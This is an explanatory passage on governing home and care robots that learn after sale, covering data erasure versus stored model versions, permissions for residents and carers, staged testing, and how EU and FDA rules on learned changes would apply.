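
Keeping old versions for emergencies conflicts with deleting users' data. If a family asks the maker in June to remove its data, and in July the maker restores the weights from May, every robot gets back what the fleet learned from that family. The maker should label each saved version with the homes whose data helped train it, and delete versions it no longer needs.

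### Who may change or reset a carer's robot

In a home with carers, people may disagree about whether to undo a change. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on robots that support older people. It recommends that future systems publish "explicit adaptation budgets", can roll back safely to a stable baseline, and include simple tests that show when personalisation is causing false alarms or discomfort.

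They don't define an adaptation budget, but it could sensibly mean a limit on how far a robot may change before a person checks it. For example, a robot might be allowed to change the distance it usually keeps from someone's chair by up to 10 centimetres a month without asking.

The researchers also want separate permissions for residents, families and staff, and a log of when anyone turns personalisation on, pauses it or reverses it. They report that relatives sometimes want more monitoring than the resident does. A resident could therefore pause any adaptation that affects her own room, while her daughter could suggest changes and staff could adjust the cleaning schedule. A carer could ask for the back door to be left unlocked, but only a resident could set that rule.

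Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also propose testing in stages, first in simulation, then in the laboratory, in pilot studies and in long-term use. They would track the same measures at every stage, including near misses, false alarms per resident per day, carers' workload and the time a robot takes to recover from a fault. They note that enthusiasm for care robots often fades after the first few weeks, so a two-week trial could make an update look more welcome than it will be later. They based these recommendations on other studies and did not test the budgets or permissions themselves.

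### Laws on products that change after sale

Few of the laws on learning products have home robots in mind. This table shows how they would probably apply to a robot that only does housework, as of October 2026:

| Law | In effect from | Would it reach the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Probably, unless the robot counts as a household appliance |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Mostly not, though a learned safety function might qualify |
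| EU right to erasure | 25 May 2018 | Yes for recordings, uncertain for trained weights |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | Yes |
| FDA change control plans | Current guidance from August 2025 | No, unless the maker sells it for a medical purpose |

The EU adopted its Machinery Regulation (*Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery*, 2023) before any company was selling humanoid robots that do housework. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, notes that the regulation protects consumers as well as professional users. But it excludes household appliances that already fall under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A humanoid that can lift heavy objects near children is harder to classify than a robot vacuum cleaner, which easily fits that exclusion.

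If the regulation applies, whether a robot must go through its strictest procedure depends on what the learning controls. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists the products that need assessment by an independent body, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Safety components include a network that learns when to stop for a toddler, but not one that learns how to scrub pans. This gives makers a legal reason, as well as an engineering one, to keep safety limits fixed and separate from the learned policy.

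The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A robot that retrains its own extra weights overnight seems to fit. It is less clear whether the term covers a robot that receives finished weights from its maker, though Intertek warns that it covers much more than many engineers might assume. For any self-evolving machine, the maker's risk assessment has to cover the machine's behaviour after sale, in particular its tasks and movement space, according to *The new Machinery Regulation is published* by CEMA, the trade association for farm machinery.

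The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that anyone who substantially modifies a machine also has to assess the risks. A modification counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. An owner who corrects her robot in a way it was built to accept is therefore probably not substantially modifying it.

The AI Act places its stricter duties on high-risk systems, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't include housework, but a learned function that protects people from the robot's arm might qualify as a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, so a maker has to read them together to see which duties cover such a component. The amendments postponed the high-risk duties and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to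 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Two of the Act's rules for high-risk systems address learning after sale. Article 15 requires makers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Alexa had a related problem because its rewrites changed the logs it learned from.

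Under the other rule, a substantial modification normally requires a new assessment for approval. *Recital 128* exempts learned changes if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. Since a maker can't list every lesson that 10,000 households will teach, it could set limits in advance, for example by allowing new ways to scrub a pan as long as the robot never exceeds a stated force.

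Under the right to erasure in the General Data Protection Regulation, people in the EU can ask a company to erase their personal data, for instance after withdrawing consent, and the company normally has a month to respond. The right has exceptions, but it covers voice recordings of both owners and their dinner guests. The regulation doesn't specify whether the company must also change a network trained on the recordings. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said that regulators must decide case by case whether a trained model is anonymous. A shared policy that outputs only arm movements is more likely to count as anonymous than weights fitted to one kosher household, which could reveal the family's religion.

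Under the new Product Liability Directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A maker could therefore have to compensate someone injured by a change that a robot learned from a correction in another user's home.

The FDA's change control plans are the most detailed model for approving learned changes in advance. The agency reviews the plan along with the medical device, and the maker can then release the planned changes without applying again. The current edition of the FDA's guidance (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that a plan should also specify whether changes are automatic or manual, and whether they are global or local, a choice robot makers also face with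 each correction. In the 2024 edition, the FDA recommends explaining which local conditions justify a local change. The agency also asks whether the maker has criteria or a plan for rolling back an update, and how the maker will detect worse results in particular groups of patients.

This guidance isn't legally binding and covers only medical devices, such as products for diagnosing or treating disease. It doesn't cover a robot sold to wash dishes, even if its owner is ill. The robot's maker could still use the method, with outside reviewers taking the agency's place.

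Such a plan would suit lessons the maker can predict, such as better scrubbing, more than unexpected lessons from owners. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains hospital software that detects when a patient becomes unstable, and the new version turns out to predict the problem before it starts. The company can't advertise that ability without a new application, because its plan didn't cover it. Under a similar plan, a robot maker approved for lessons about washing dishes would have to apply again if owners began teaching their robots to hand out pills.
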